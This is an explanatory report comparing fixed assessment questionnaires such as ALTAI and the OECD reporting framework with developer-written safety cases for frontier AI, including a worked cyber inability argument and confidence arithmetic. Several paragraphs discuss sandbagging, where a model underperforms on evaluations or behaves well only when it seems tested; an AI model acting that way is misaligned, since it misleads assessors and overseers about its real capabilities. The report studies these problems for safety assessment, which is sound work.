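# Fixed question lists versus developer-written safety cases for frontier AI models

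## Two ways of asking a developer to show that a model is safe

A safety assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model examines whether the model could cause serious harm, ideally before many people use it. Regulators, business customers and independent assessors can rarely do this alone, because the developer holds the model, most of the test results and much of the expertise. They therefore have to ask the developer to show that the model is safe. They can put the same list of questions to every developer, or they can have each developer write its own argument that a particular model is safe in a particular use. Both methods have a long history in other industries, and both can fail. Which one fails worse probably depends on whether the developer is careless or lying.

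Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next. Being general-purpose makes them hard to assess, because nobody can list their uses in advance. An engineer who certifies a lift brake knows what the brake is for, whereas the same AI model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

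### The two instruments

A fixed question list is a set of questions or tests that is the same for every developer and written by someone other than the developer. It can be a questionnaire or a standard test set. Developers answer a questionnaire in words, explaining, for example, whether they have considered how people might misuse the system and what they have done about it. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) piloted a list of this kind in 2019. In a standard test set, every model attempts the same tasks and receives a score, such as the share of tasks solved. Questionnaire answers rest on the developer's account of its own work, while a score comes from the model's behaviour. A dishonest developer could therefore cheat by writing false answers to a questionnaire or by training the model on the test tasks.

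A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has three parts: a claim, the data or analysis offered as evidence, and an argument for why that evidence is sufficient for the claim. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is not a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices, and that the reader should presume the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case before a decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. Some frontier developers publish "risk reports", in which they argue how large the risk from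 their models is. These often function as safety cases.

Red teaming is testing by people or programs that search for failures and adapt to what they find. If the model refuses a request, a red-teamer will reword it and try again, which a standard test set cannot do. A questionnaire may include a question about red teaming, and a developer may cite the results in a safety case.

Both methods can be applied to the same danger, such as a model that can help a person with no technical training break into a company's computer network. This danger is current. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reached the level of hacking ability that the company labels critical in August 2026.

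With a questionnaire, the assessor would ask whether and how the developer has looked into this kind of misuse, and what safeguards it has. With a standard test set, the assessor would give the model the same hacking exercises as every other model and count how many it solves.

An assessor who wants a safety case would let the developer choose the questions and tests, and would ask it to defend a claim. The claim might be that the model, as the company intends to sell it, gives an unskilled person no serious help in breaking into a network. The developer could support this with what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm even if it tries. The evidence would be the model's failure on hacking exercises. The developer would also have to explain why a model that fails the exercises would fail against a real network. If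 the model solves the exercises, the developer can no longer use the inability argument and has to argue from its safeguards instead.

### From rules to goals

The choice between the two methods resembles one that safety regulators have faced for more than a century. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery in England broke and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts. In *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) compared that law with the British regulations of 1984, which followed an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. The 1984 regulations required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to write a safety case instead of prescribing particular equipment. The safety case had to show that the manufacturer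 had identified the major hazards (conditions of the system that could lead to harm) and had them under control. Cullen explained the change by the nature of large accidents. They often require several factors to coincide, and the same combination is unlikely to recur, so a law written in response to one accident may do little to prevent another.

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. An older-style rule requires the owner to put up a one-metre-high rail at the edge, whereas a goal requires the owner to prevent people from falling over. Under the goal, the owner chooses how to do this and must convince the regulator that the method works.

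The nuclear industry arrived at safety cases differently. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, although the inspectors at first had no authority over the Windscale site, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The resulting licensing system did not replace an older set of rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the nuclear safety case to 1965. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped the construction of reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly 18 months, and the national electricity company feared more such demands late in construction. This commercial worry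 also led to the practice of submitting a preliminary safety report before building starts.

Offshore oil regulation first moved in the opposite direction, toward detailed rules. When the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965 and thirteen men died, the government had little more than an industry code of practice to rely on, and its only sanction was to revoke a company's licence. The inquiry recommended a detailed statutory code. An Act of 1971 called for the regulations, but officials did not complete them until 1980, and the rules on well control came last (Paterson, 2011, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*). By then, opinion on land had turned against detailed rules. A committee under Lord Robens had reported in 1972 that Britain had too much safety law, some 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations, and that the detail gave people the impression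 that safety was the government's responsibility.

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Cullen, who led the inquiry, concluded that night-shift workers had tried to restart a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. His report of November 1990 recommended that every operator submit a safety case. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and from 1992 the regulator had to accept the safety case before an installation could operate.

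Cullen's reasons, as Vielvoye (1990) summarised them for the oil industry, were that many existing regulations imposed solutions instead of objectives, that they lagged behind the technology, and that companies risked putting compliance ahead of wider questions of safety. Paterson draws out another reason, which is that detailed rules are poorly suited to dangers that arise when components interact, as they did on Piper Alpha. Penny and colleagues, some of whom worked for Britain's aviation regulator, argued that a company that has done everything the rules require has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the fault appears to lie with the rules and whoever wrote them. They also warned that rules preserve the best practice of the year they were written and may prevent a company from doing better.

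That last complaint applies to AI too. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework for managing severe risks in December 2023, and by August 2026, eWeek reported, the company considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Age is a problem for any text that fixes its concerns in advance, even one that a developer wrote for itself, as OpenAI did. But a developer can presumably revise its own text faster than a regulator can revise a rule for a whole industry.

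This history counts less against a fixed question list than it may seem, because the rules on Piper Alpha were weakly enforced. Cullen found the government's inspections of the platform "superficial to the point of being little use". In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1990), the opposition MP Frank Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and the minister replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. Detailed rules may have done well where inspectors were active. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, mentions British regulations of 1965 that required a check of every safety device on a power press after each setting of its tools. Many people credited them with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubted that anyone had studied the cause in detail and gave much of the credit to enforcement. On Piper Alpha, the operator's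 own system of work permits, which was meant to stop one crew from using equipment that another had taken apart, also failed.

Asking a question also differs from setting a rule. Cullen separated legislation that specifies a safety measure, such as a second mineshaft, from legislation that specifies the steps for finding hazards and assessing risks, and he objected mainly to detail in the first kind. Many questions that an assessor might ask an AI developer concern the steps. A developer asked "Have you tested whether the model helps with hacking?" is not being told what to build, but, as with the mineshaft rule, an outsider has decided beforehand where to look. Cullen wanted a mixture, with goals as the main regulations and detailed rules where only one solution would do. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases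 reduce accidents, although most practitioners believe that they work.

Both approaches are now used for frontier models. The closest thing to a fixed list in law is the set of common requirements in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices line up with both. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, but criticize work on frontier AI for mostly treating the safety case as something to write after development, when engineers in other fields start it at the design stage.

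### Careless developers, deceptive developers and models that behave differently under test

A negligent developer overlooks a danger or fails to investigate it, but does not try to mislead anyone. A deceptive developer knows of a danger, or avoids learning of it, and tries to make the assessor believe there is none.

Occidental, the company that ran Piper Alpha, looks negligent in Cullen's account. Its managers heard of no problems with the work permits and assumed that all was well. If they had instead discouraged staff from reporting problems and then shown an inspector the empty file as proof of safety, that would have been deception, but the file would have looked the same. Wilkinson, who managed an offshore safety team in the Australian government, observed that safety cases often did not match the installations they described. Some badly run sites submitted cases that made them look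 better than they were, and some well-run sites submitted poor cases. He did not say how many of the flattering cases were dishonest, and a reader probably could not tell from the document alone.

Negligence and deception require different remedies. A negligent developer may never have thought of the network attack, so asking about it could be enough to start an investigation. The same question is less likely to help with a deceptive developer, who has already thought of the attack and prepared an answer.

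The model can also make results misleading, either by performing below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving well only when the situation looks like a test. Writing for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list possible sandbagging by future models as an open problem and admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Such a model could lead even an honest and careful developer to report a false result. This problem affects both instruments, since the score on a standard test and the evidence in a safety case may come from the same exercises. However, a company that trains its model to fail the exercises on purpose is itself being deceptive.

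### Three yardsticks

Detection power is the probability that an instrument reveals a serious danger when one exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where it was low. When staff began to use a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Detection power does not account for false alarms. An assessor who rejected every model would never miss a danger but would also reject every safe model, so a comparison of detection power is useful only between instruments that let safe models through at similar rates.

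Gaming resistance is how much of that detection power remains when the developer knows the instrument and works to pass it. Suppose ten models share the same serious danger. A test set that the developers have never seen reveals it in eight of them. After the developers have studied the test set and trained their models on it, it reveals the danger in only two, so a quarter of its detection power remains. Another method reveals the danger in five models at first, and in four once the developers work against it. The test set is better against negligent developers, but the other method is better against deceptive ones. An assessor who measured only detection power would pick the test set for both.

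Auditability is how far, and with how much effort, an outsider can check what the developer submitted. Specific requirements have an obvious advantage here. An inspector can count mineshafts, and Cullen granted that the more specific a law is, the easier it is to detect a breach and to treat companies consistently. He also said that specific law tends to become rigid and outdated and cannot cover every contingency. Specificity can therefore raise auditability but lower detection power. An assessor might confirm that every answer on a list is true and still miss the network attack because no question covered it.

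A method of showing safety can also be easy to audit without being hard to game, and vice versa. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a published test and get the same score, but the rerun will not reveal whether the developer trained the model on the answers. A safety case has the opposite problem when its best evidence is an internal experiment. The experiment may have found a danger that no standard test would find, but an outsider who cannot repeat it has to trust the developer's account of the result.

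## How a fixed question list works, and what the European pilot found

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) wrote the best-known fixed question list for AI. Its 52 members, from civil society, universities and industry, started work in June 2018 and presented ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019. According to the group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation should keep people in control of the system, make it technically robust and safe, protect privacy and manage data well, be transparent, treat a diverse public fairly, consider the effects on society and the environment, and be accountable for the results.

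For each requirement, the guidelines listed questions for organisations to ask about their own AI systems. The group tested these questions in a public pilot in the second half of 2019. On 17 July 2020 it presented a revised version, known as ALTAI, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). A research centre in Cork, Ireland, built a website where anyone can fill in the list.

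### One question, from its wording to the result

*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) reproduces some of ALTAI's questions, including "Did you red-team and/or pen-test the system?" In a penetration test, or pen test, specialists attack a computer system with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. The question belongs to technical robustness and safety, the requirement with the most questions.

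The 2019 pilot version was less specific on the subject. Its questions on attack and security appear in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*. Developers had to say whether they had assessed the forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable, considered different types of vulnerability, such as polluted data, and put measures in place against attacks. None of the questions mentioned a penetration test. A developer could honestly claim to have "considered" attacks after one meeting about them. A penetration test has a date, a team and usually a written report, so an auditor would at least know what to ask for.

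In the pilot version, developers also had to say whether they had considered dual use, meaning use for harm as well as for good, and, if so, whether they had taken suitable precautions, which could include not releasing the system. This question comes closer than a penetration test to addressing the danger of a model that helps an unskilled person break into a company's network. A penetration tester tries to break into the developer's system, and may never try to use that system to break into someone else's. Red-teamers might, if they think of it. But the ALTAI question joins red-teaming and penetration testing with "and/or", so a developer that has done only the penetration test can truthfully answer yes.

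*How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, recommends that a developer assemble a mixed team, with people such as designers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. On the ALTAI website, the team picks from set answers or types its own, and some answers determine which questions come next. The team describes the system in the white questions, and its answers to the blue ones contribute to a list of recommendations. In the red ones, the organisation rates its own compliance with the requirement. The rating scale runs from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023).

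A yes to ALTAI's question about testing could mean a month's work by an outside firm or an afternoon's work by a junior employee. It could also mean that a test found a serious hole the developer never closed, because the question covers only whether the test took place, not its result. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which counts 63 questions in ALTAI, similarly argues that a yes or no is not enough for the robustness questions and that designers should justify why they chose one safeguard over another. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* includes red-team exercises and penetration-testing reports among its examples of evidence for robustness. A conscientious team could collect all of this evidence, but ALTAI does not provide an assessor to read it.

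At the end, the team receives recommendations and a chart with seven spokes, one for each requirement. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the scores, or what the tool does with their answers.

The results, including the chart, are confidential and available only to the user. Under the disclaimer, the members of the expert group do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A regulator or customer could ask the developer for its chart, but would see only the developer's self-assessment.

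ALTAI's question list is also not entirely fixed, because organisations may select the elements relevant to their system and add others as they see fit. A developer that considers the penetration test irrelevant can leave that question out, and two developers' charts may be based on different questions. An assessor who wanted to compare developers would have to require them to answer the same questions.

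These features make more sense given that the HLEG wanted to help organisations understand the risks of their own systems. People will probably admit a weakness more readily when no outsider can read the answer. The list helps a careless developer that reaches the testing question, realises that nobody has done a test and orders one, even though no regulator learns of it. A deceptive developer, however, gets a chart that it can choose to show to others or keep private.

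### The pilot of 2019

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, participants could give feedback in three ways. Those who had registered could complete an online survey, organisations could volunteer for an in-depth interview, and anyone could share experience of good practice through the European AI Alliance, an online community that passed its written feedback to the experts.

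By early October the group had received more than 100 questionnaires covering the entire list and was planning 50 interviews for the following month, according to the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* (2019). A few days before the pilot closed, the law firm Reed Smith reported that over 450 stakeholders had registered. The Commission later said that over 350 took part, so a fair number of those who registered may never have submitted anything.

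The feedback covered four areas for improvement: feasibility (how much work the list required), content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. In response, the HLEG shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, made the wording clearer and more consistent, and let users skip questions that their earlier answers had made unnecessary. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which must have mattered to companies that could not tell whether answering "no" meant they were breaking the law.

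The group also cut down on adjectives that were open to interpretation, which could make answers easier for an outsider to check. In the pilot's question on dual use, for example, the developer had to say whether it had taken "suitable" preventative measures, and could decide for itself what that meant. An auditor can dispute whether a measure exists much more easily than whether it is suitable.

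Some participants published their views. MedTech Europe (2019), which represents makers of medical technology, welcomed the list as a self-assessment tool for companies and proposed adjustments to make it more useful. A working group at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, published an evaluation in January 2020. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that contributed to it, said the evaluation aimed to suggest additions that would better protect human rights, and that a Commission director received it very positively. Each new question makes more work, so requests for additions are hard to reconcile with complaints about feasibility, and the final list was shorter than the pilot version.

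### Opinions about a list are not tests of it

Participants in the pilot reported whether they could understand the questions, whether they had the time and knowledge to answer them, and what they thought was missing. This feedback is useful because a questionnaire that people misread or abandon will not reveal much. However, it provides little evidence of how well the list detects problems, and none of how hard the list is to game.

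To test detection power, the organisers would have needed systems whose defects they already knew. They could have gathered ten AI systems with a serious defect and ten sound ones, and had teams work through the list without knowing which were defective. If the answers exposed the defect in six of the ten defective systems, and raised a false alarm over only one sound system, the list would have a detection power of 60 per cent on that sample. To measure gaming resistance, the organisers could have repeated the exercise with teams that earned a bonus for getting a defective system past an assessor.

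The Commission's accounts of the pilot mention no systems with known defects, no comparison of the answers with the systems they described, and no respondents who were trying to cheat. A participant might report that the list had led the company to discover a flaw, but without known defects, nobody could calculate what share of flaws the list caught. The pilot therefore gives no grounds for concluding that the list finds dangers or that it misses them. Nor does it show whether the list works better or worse than a safety case, since nobody wrote safety cases for the same systems. More participants would not have helped, because the missing information was about the systems.

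The participants were volunteers, and organisations that volunteer to test an ethics list are probably more conscientious than average. If they found the list hard to complete, a reluctant developer would hardly find it easier, so their complaints if anything understate the feasibility problems. But the pilot is poor evidence about how honestly other developers would answer, both because the participants were volunteers and because they had little reason to lie when the list created no legal rights or obligations. Developers would have more reason to lie if a licence or a large contract depended on their answers, and the pilot could not have shown how much this would affect their honesty.

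### Later trials of ALTAI

The review by Radclyffe and colleagues is a desk study, so it provides arguments, not measurements. They considered ALTAI a significant step forward because it moved the discussion from ethical principles to procedures companies can put in place. They thought its scope was broad enough to cover nearly every concern about AI, and they found the recommendations useful for companies that do not know where to begin.

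Radclyffe and colleagues' main criticism is that ALTAI treats unlike cases alike. It applies the same standard to all systems regardless of how dangerous they are, so software that allocates seats on an aircraft is assessed in the same way as software that helps to fly it. It also does not distinguish a start-up from a multinational, or a company's first experiment from a product its whole business depends on. The HLEG recommended that users first assess their system's effect on fundamental rights, but a bad result does not lower the ALTAI score. Radclyffe and colleagues also objected to companies assessing themselves, and wanted independent auditors and comparisons with similar companies.

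Radclyffe and colleagues are more optimistic about how a score could help a company after an accident. A company with a low score could say that it knew of the weakness and was working on it, and one with a high score could say that it had done everything anyone could reasonably expect. They present this as a way to preserve trust in the industry. This is also concerning because both companies would have an excuse, and the high-scoring company's excuse would rest on answers that nobody had checked. Penny and colleagues had raised much the same objection to detailed rules.

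Rajamäki and colleagues used ALTAI in SHAPES, an EU-funded project that tests technology to help people over 60 live at home. Three of the project's seven pilots met the conditions for the study, which included approval by an ethics committee. One used a smart mirror and a fall sensor to look after people with declining memory. Another used a camera to follow patients' rehabilitation exercises, and the third used phones and wearable devices to monitor the health of people with chronic diseases when they travelled. Each pilot's leader filled in ALTAI for the team, and the researchers then held an online workshop with each team to discuss the results.

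Across the three pilots, transparency had the best results and technical robustness and safety had the worst. The requirement on diversity and fairness produced 43 recommendations. All three teams were advised to reduce the environmental impact of their systems and to enter competitions for AI that addresses environmental problems, though this was perhaps not a priority for a fall sensor. The participants called the tool reliable and easy to use but found the recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply, and the researchers wrote a shorter list of their own.

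Each pilot had only one respondent, so the study could not establish that the tool was statistically reliable. That would require two people to assess the same system separately and reach similar scores. The pilot leaders also scored their own systems, with no separate test of, for example, whether the sensor detected a fall. The low robustness score may therefore reflect a real weakness, or the leaders may have underrated their systems.

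The recommendations did not match the scores well either. Although robustness scored worst overall, two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a similar result from an industrial trial in which a mixed team of business and technical staff filled in the questionnaire. Human oversight and societal well-being scored lower than the other requirements, yet the tool produced no recommendations for them. Rajamäki and colleagues state that high scores go with many recommendations, the reverse of what most users would expect, and note that the tool's developers have not published the scoring method.

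The colour code may explain part of this. If the recommendations depend on the blue answers and the score depends largely on how the organisation rates itself, a team could report that it had taken every step, rate the outcome as poor, and get no recommendations. This would harm careless developers most, since they rely on the tool to point out what they have overlooked.

*ETAPAS and ALTAI*, a policy brief from an EU-funded project led by Italy's finance ministry, collects a broader range of users' experience. The project reviewed 26 papers on uses of ALTAI in fields from education to the military, and gathered feedback from other European projects that had filled it in. Those projects valued having a common framework and the credibility of its authors. But they found that the questionnaire made most respondents defensive. They also found that many questions looked simple but required expertise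 and equipment that a small company might lack, and that respondents skipped many of them. They concluded that outside reviewers should cross-check the results.

Defensive answers are a warning sign, although the brief does not say how common they were. Someone who reads each question as an accusation will tend to choose the answer that ends the questioning, even if few people would call that lying. The brief also reports a concern in the legal literature that a committee could manipulate ALTAI to get a false result and improve its reputation, but it gives no case of this happening. Writers on cybersecurity complained that the list left out adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model go wrong, though the brief notes that this may have changed since the pilot version.

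ETAPAS was developing a rival assessment for public bodies, so it had some incentive to find fault with ALTAI. The teams that tested ETAPAS's own list found it unclear in places and slow to complete. Teams whose technology was at an early stage found it easier to imagine risks than teams with a nearly finished product, who had trouble thinking beyond the current design. If that holds more widely, developers will be least able to use a list if they receive it just before release.

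Most of these trials involved narrow products such as sensors or chatbots, and researchers have also applied ALTAI to driver assistance. None of them involved a frontier model.

### The lists that frontier developers answer

Frontier developers do answer a different list. In 2023 the G7 group of large economies started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum, wrote a questionnaire for organisations to report how their practices compare with the code. A pilot with 20 organisations in 10 countries ran from July to September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025.

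On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced it with a simpler version, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions for its role, and covers newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations had promised to complete it.

The public list of submissions contained 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea reported in both years. Mistral AI, a French developer of frontier models, was among those that had promised a report in May, but the list did not yet include one from the company.

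Unlike an ALTAI chart, these reports are public and carry the organisation's name. A rival, a journalist or a former employee can read a developer's claims and contradict them, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. Outside readers are the only check, because the OECD does not review, screen or verify submissions before it publishes them, and it leaves the organisations responsible for their accuracy. Submissions also must not include confidential or sensitive information. This rule is sensible, since a public report on an unrepaired security hole would help attackers, but it prevents a developer that answers "yes" to penetration testing from including the document an auditor would most want to see.

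This limits what anyone can learn from analysing the reports together. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed submissions from 20 organisations in the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) summarised the result as leading developers "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysis found only that developers had reported taking such steps. The reports may well be accurate, but a developer could have submitted the same text without doing the work. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026, under the same arrangement.

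The OECD promotes the framework as a source of "comparable information" (OECD, 2026). A shared questionnaire does make it easier to see which developers have answered a question and which have avoided it, but readers can compare only the developers' descriptions of their practices. Two companies may both report that they red-team their models before release, even if one employs fifty people to do it and the other employs two.

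Academics led by a group at Stanford University started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. They, not the developers, score each company against a published list of indicators on topics such as training data, computing power and usage policies. This makes it harder for a company to get credit for a vague answer. But the points are for disclosure, not safety, so a company could score higher by publishing alarming test results than by withholding reassuring ones.

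## How a developer-written safety case works

Most of the work in writing a safety case is explaining why the information the developer gives, if true, would mean that its model is safe. The OECD's questionnaire does not require this explanation. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, arguments and evidence, and treat the claims as part of the arguments.

The objective states what has to be true for the model to be safe enough. It must describe an outcome, so "we tested the model with the best available methods" would not qualify. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

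The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In the same example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to a staff member. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. An assessor should read the scope closely, because a case for a model that stays on the company's own computers does not cover the same model once anyone can download it.

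*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, and an argument as the rule that leads from what people already know or assume to the claim. For example, "The model solved 12 per cent of the hacking exercises" is evidence, and "the model cannot help a beginner break into a power company's network" is a claim. A standard test set produces the score, but readers have to supply the argument that connects it to the claim.

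### Drawing the argument as a tree

Safety cases can be long, so engineers often draw them as trees. In a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the broadest claim is at the top and branches into more specific claims until evidence can support each one directly.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument to link one level of claims to the next. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a separate claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test, so "the model is bad at finding security holes" becomes "the model fails this set of exercises in finding security holes".

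Each step also depends on a side-claim. For decomposition, it is that the parts cover everything, and for substitution, that the exercises resemble the real situation. An assessor with little time would do well to start with the side-claims, because a developer can easily state them in a line without supporting them.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) works much like CAE but has more symbols. In GSN, claims are called "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions". It also has separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications, and two kinds of connecting line. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

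A tree makes it easy to spot some gaps that a reader could easily miss in fifty pages of prose. Feakins and colleagues noticed that, in the tree Goemans and colleagues published, the evidence is attached directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. But a tree with every box filled in may still contain false claims.

### A worked example: arguing that a model cannot help a beginner hack

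Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which has to hold even if the model has no safeguards. The top claim is that releasing the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. They state the limit on acceptable risk in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a frontier model reliably against a numerical one. They also assume that someone outside the safety case has already weighed the model's benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable. If no one has, the developer sets its own limit, and the assessor has to accept it or propose another.

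The developer then divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which resemble nothing seen before. It can test for conventional attacks. For novel attacks, it relies on monitoring how people use the model after release, with procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. To accept this, an assessor has to believe that the developer would notice a new kind of attack in time and would switch off a product that earns it money. Goemans and colleagues list both points as defeaters.

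The developer then sets out risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The attacker might be a data analyst with no more than $1,000 and several weeks to spare. The danger is that the AI model makes the analyst as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

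Nobody can test every combination, so the developer focuses on the ones that require the least skill. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder attacks. The developer has to judge which attacks are easiest and whether it has overlooked any, including methods that governments may keep secret. The ranking could also be wrong because an attack that people find difficult might be fairly easy for a model.

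A developer cannot test the model by having it attack a real power station, so it chooses proxy tasks. In the template these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether it can discover weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them. The developer also needs to know how people score without the model. Suppose apprentices solve 40 per cent of the exercises and non-experts solve 10 per cent. If the developer sets the threshold at the apprentices' score, a model that raises non-experts to 35 per cent passes, even though it has more than tripled their score.

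An assessor therefore has to accept the exercises, the threshold and the human scores it is based on. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on. The human scores are uncertain too, because volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as a criminal would. An outside expert could review the choice of tasks before anyone runs them.

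The developer also chooses the test set-up. It can have people attempt the exercises with the model's help, which shows most directly whether the model makes beginners more capable, but such experiments are expensive. It can also let the model work alone or with hints from an evaluator. These automated tests matter because an attacker might build a program that uses the model to carry out an attack, and that program could do better than a person typing questions. Goemans and colleagues describe the number of set-ups needed as an open question.

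Finally, the developer reports the results and argues that it brought out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may fail an exercise only because the evaluators wrote a poor prompt or gave it no web browser. Where the risk demands the highest standard, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, the tools and the model's training on similar tasks until further work brings little gain. They also want an independent reviewer to read the transcripts. The developer still has to decide when to stop, and a hostile state might get more out of the model by training it on a private collection of security holes. One remedy is to set the passing score low enough to leave a margin for such gains.

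A model that deliberately underperforms would also spoil the results. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this. As a check, they suggested training the model further on successful solutions, but they admitted that this might not bring out hidden abilities.

The inability argument has since become difficult to make about hacking for the strongest models. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An argument from safeguards needs quite a different tree of claims below the top claim.

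### How doubts add up

The top claim depends on all of these judgements, and any of them could be wrong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template to see how confident anyone could be in the whole case.

The reviewers check the logic first. If a defeater is correct, or if nobody can settle whether it is, the claim it challenges loses its support, and so does every claim above it. The reviewers assign probabilities to the lowest claims and combine them only once the logic holds.

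These probabilities describe confidence in the argument and are separate from any probability stated in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sunny days prove right 19 times out of 20 can have 95 per cent confidence in the next one. Likewise, a developer can have little confidence in a sweeping claim, such as "the model poses no cyber risk", but a lot in a modest one, such as "the chance of damage above a certain sum is no more than 1 per cent".

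There are two simple ways to combine the probabilities. If the claims are independent of one another, the reviewer multiplies them:

P(top claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Alternatively, the reviewer adds up the doubts and subtracts them from one:

P(top claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The second formula gives a cautious minimum, which holds however the doubts are related.

Suppose a safety case depends on seven statements and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the statements are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. Without that assumption, adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of 65 per cent. So even though the assessor found each statement convincing, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95 per cent sure of all seven, the assessor would need to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each.

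Barrett and colleagues got that last figure from a seven-part fragment of the cyber template. The fragment concerned whether the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. A full safety case has many more parts, and with fifty, each would need about 99.9 per cent confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could honestly be so sure, especially about future events.

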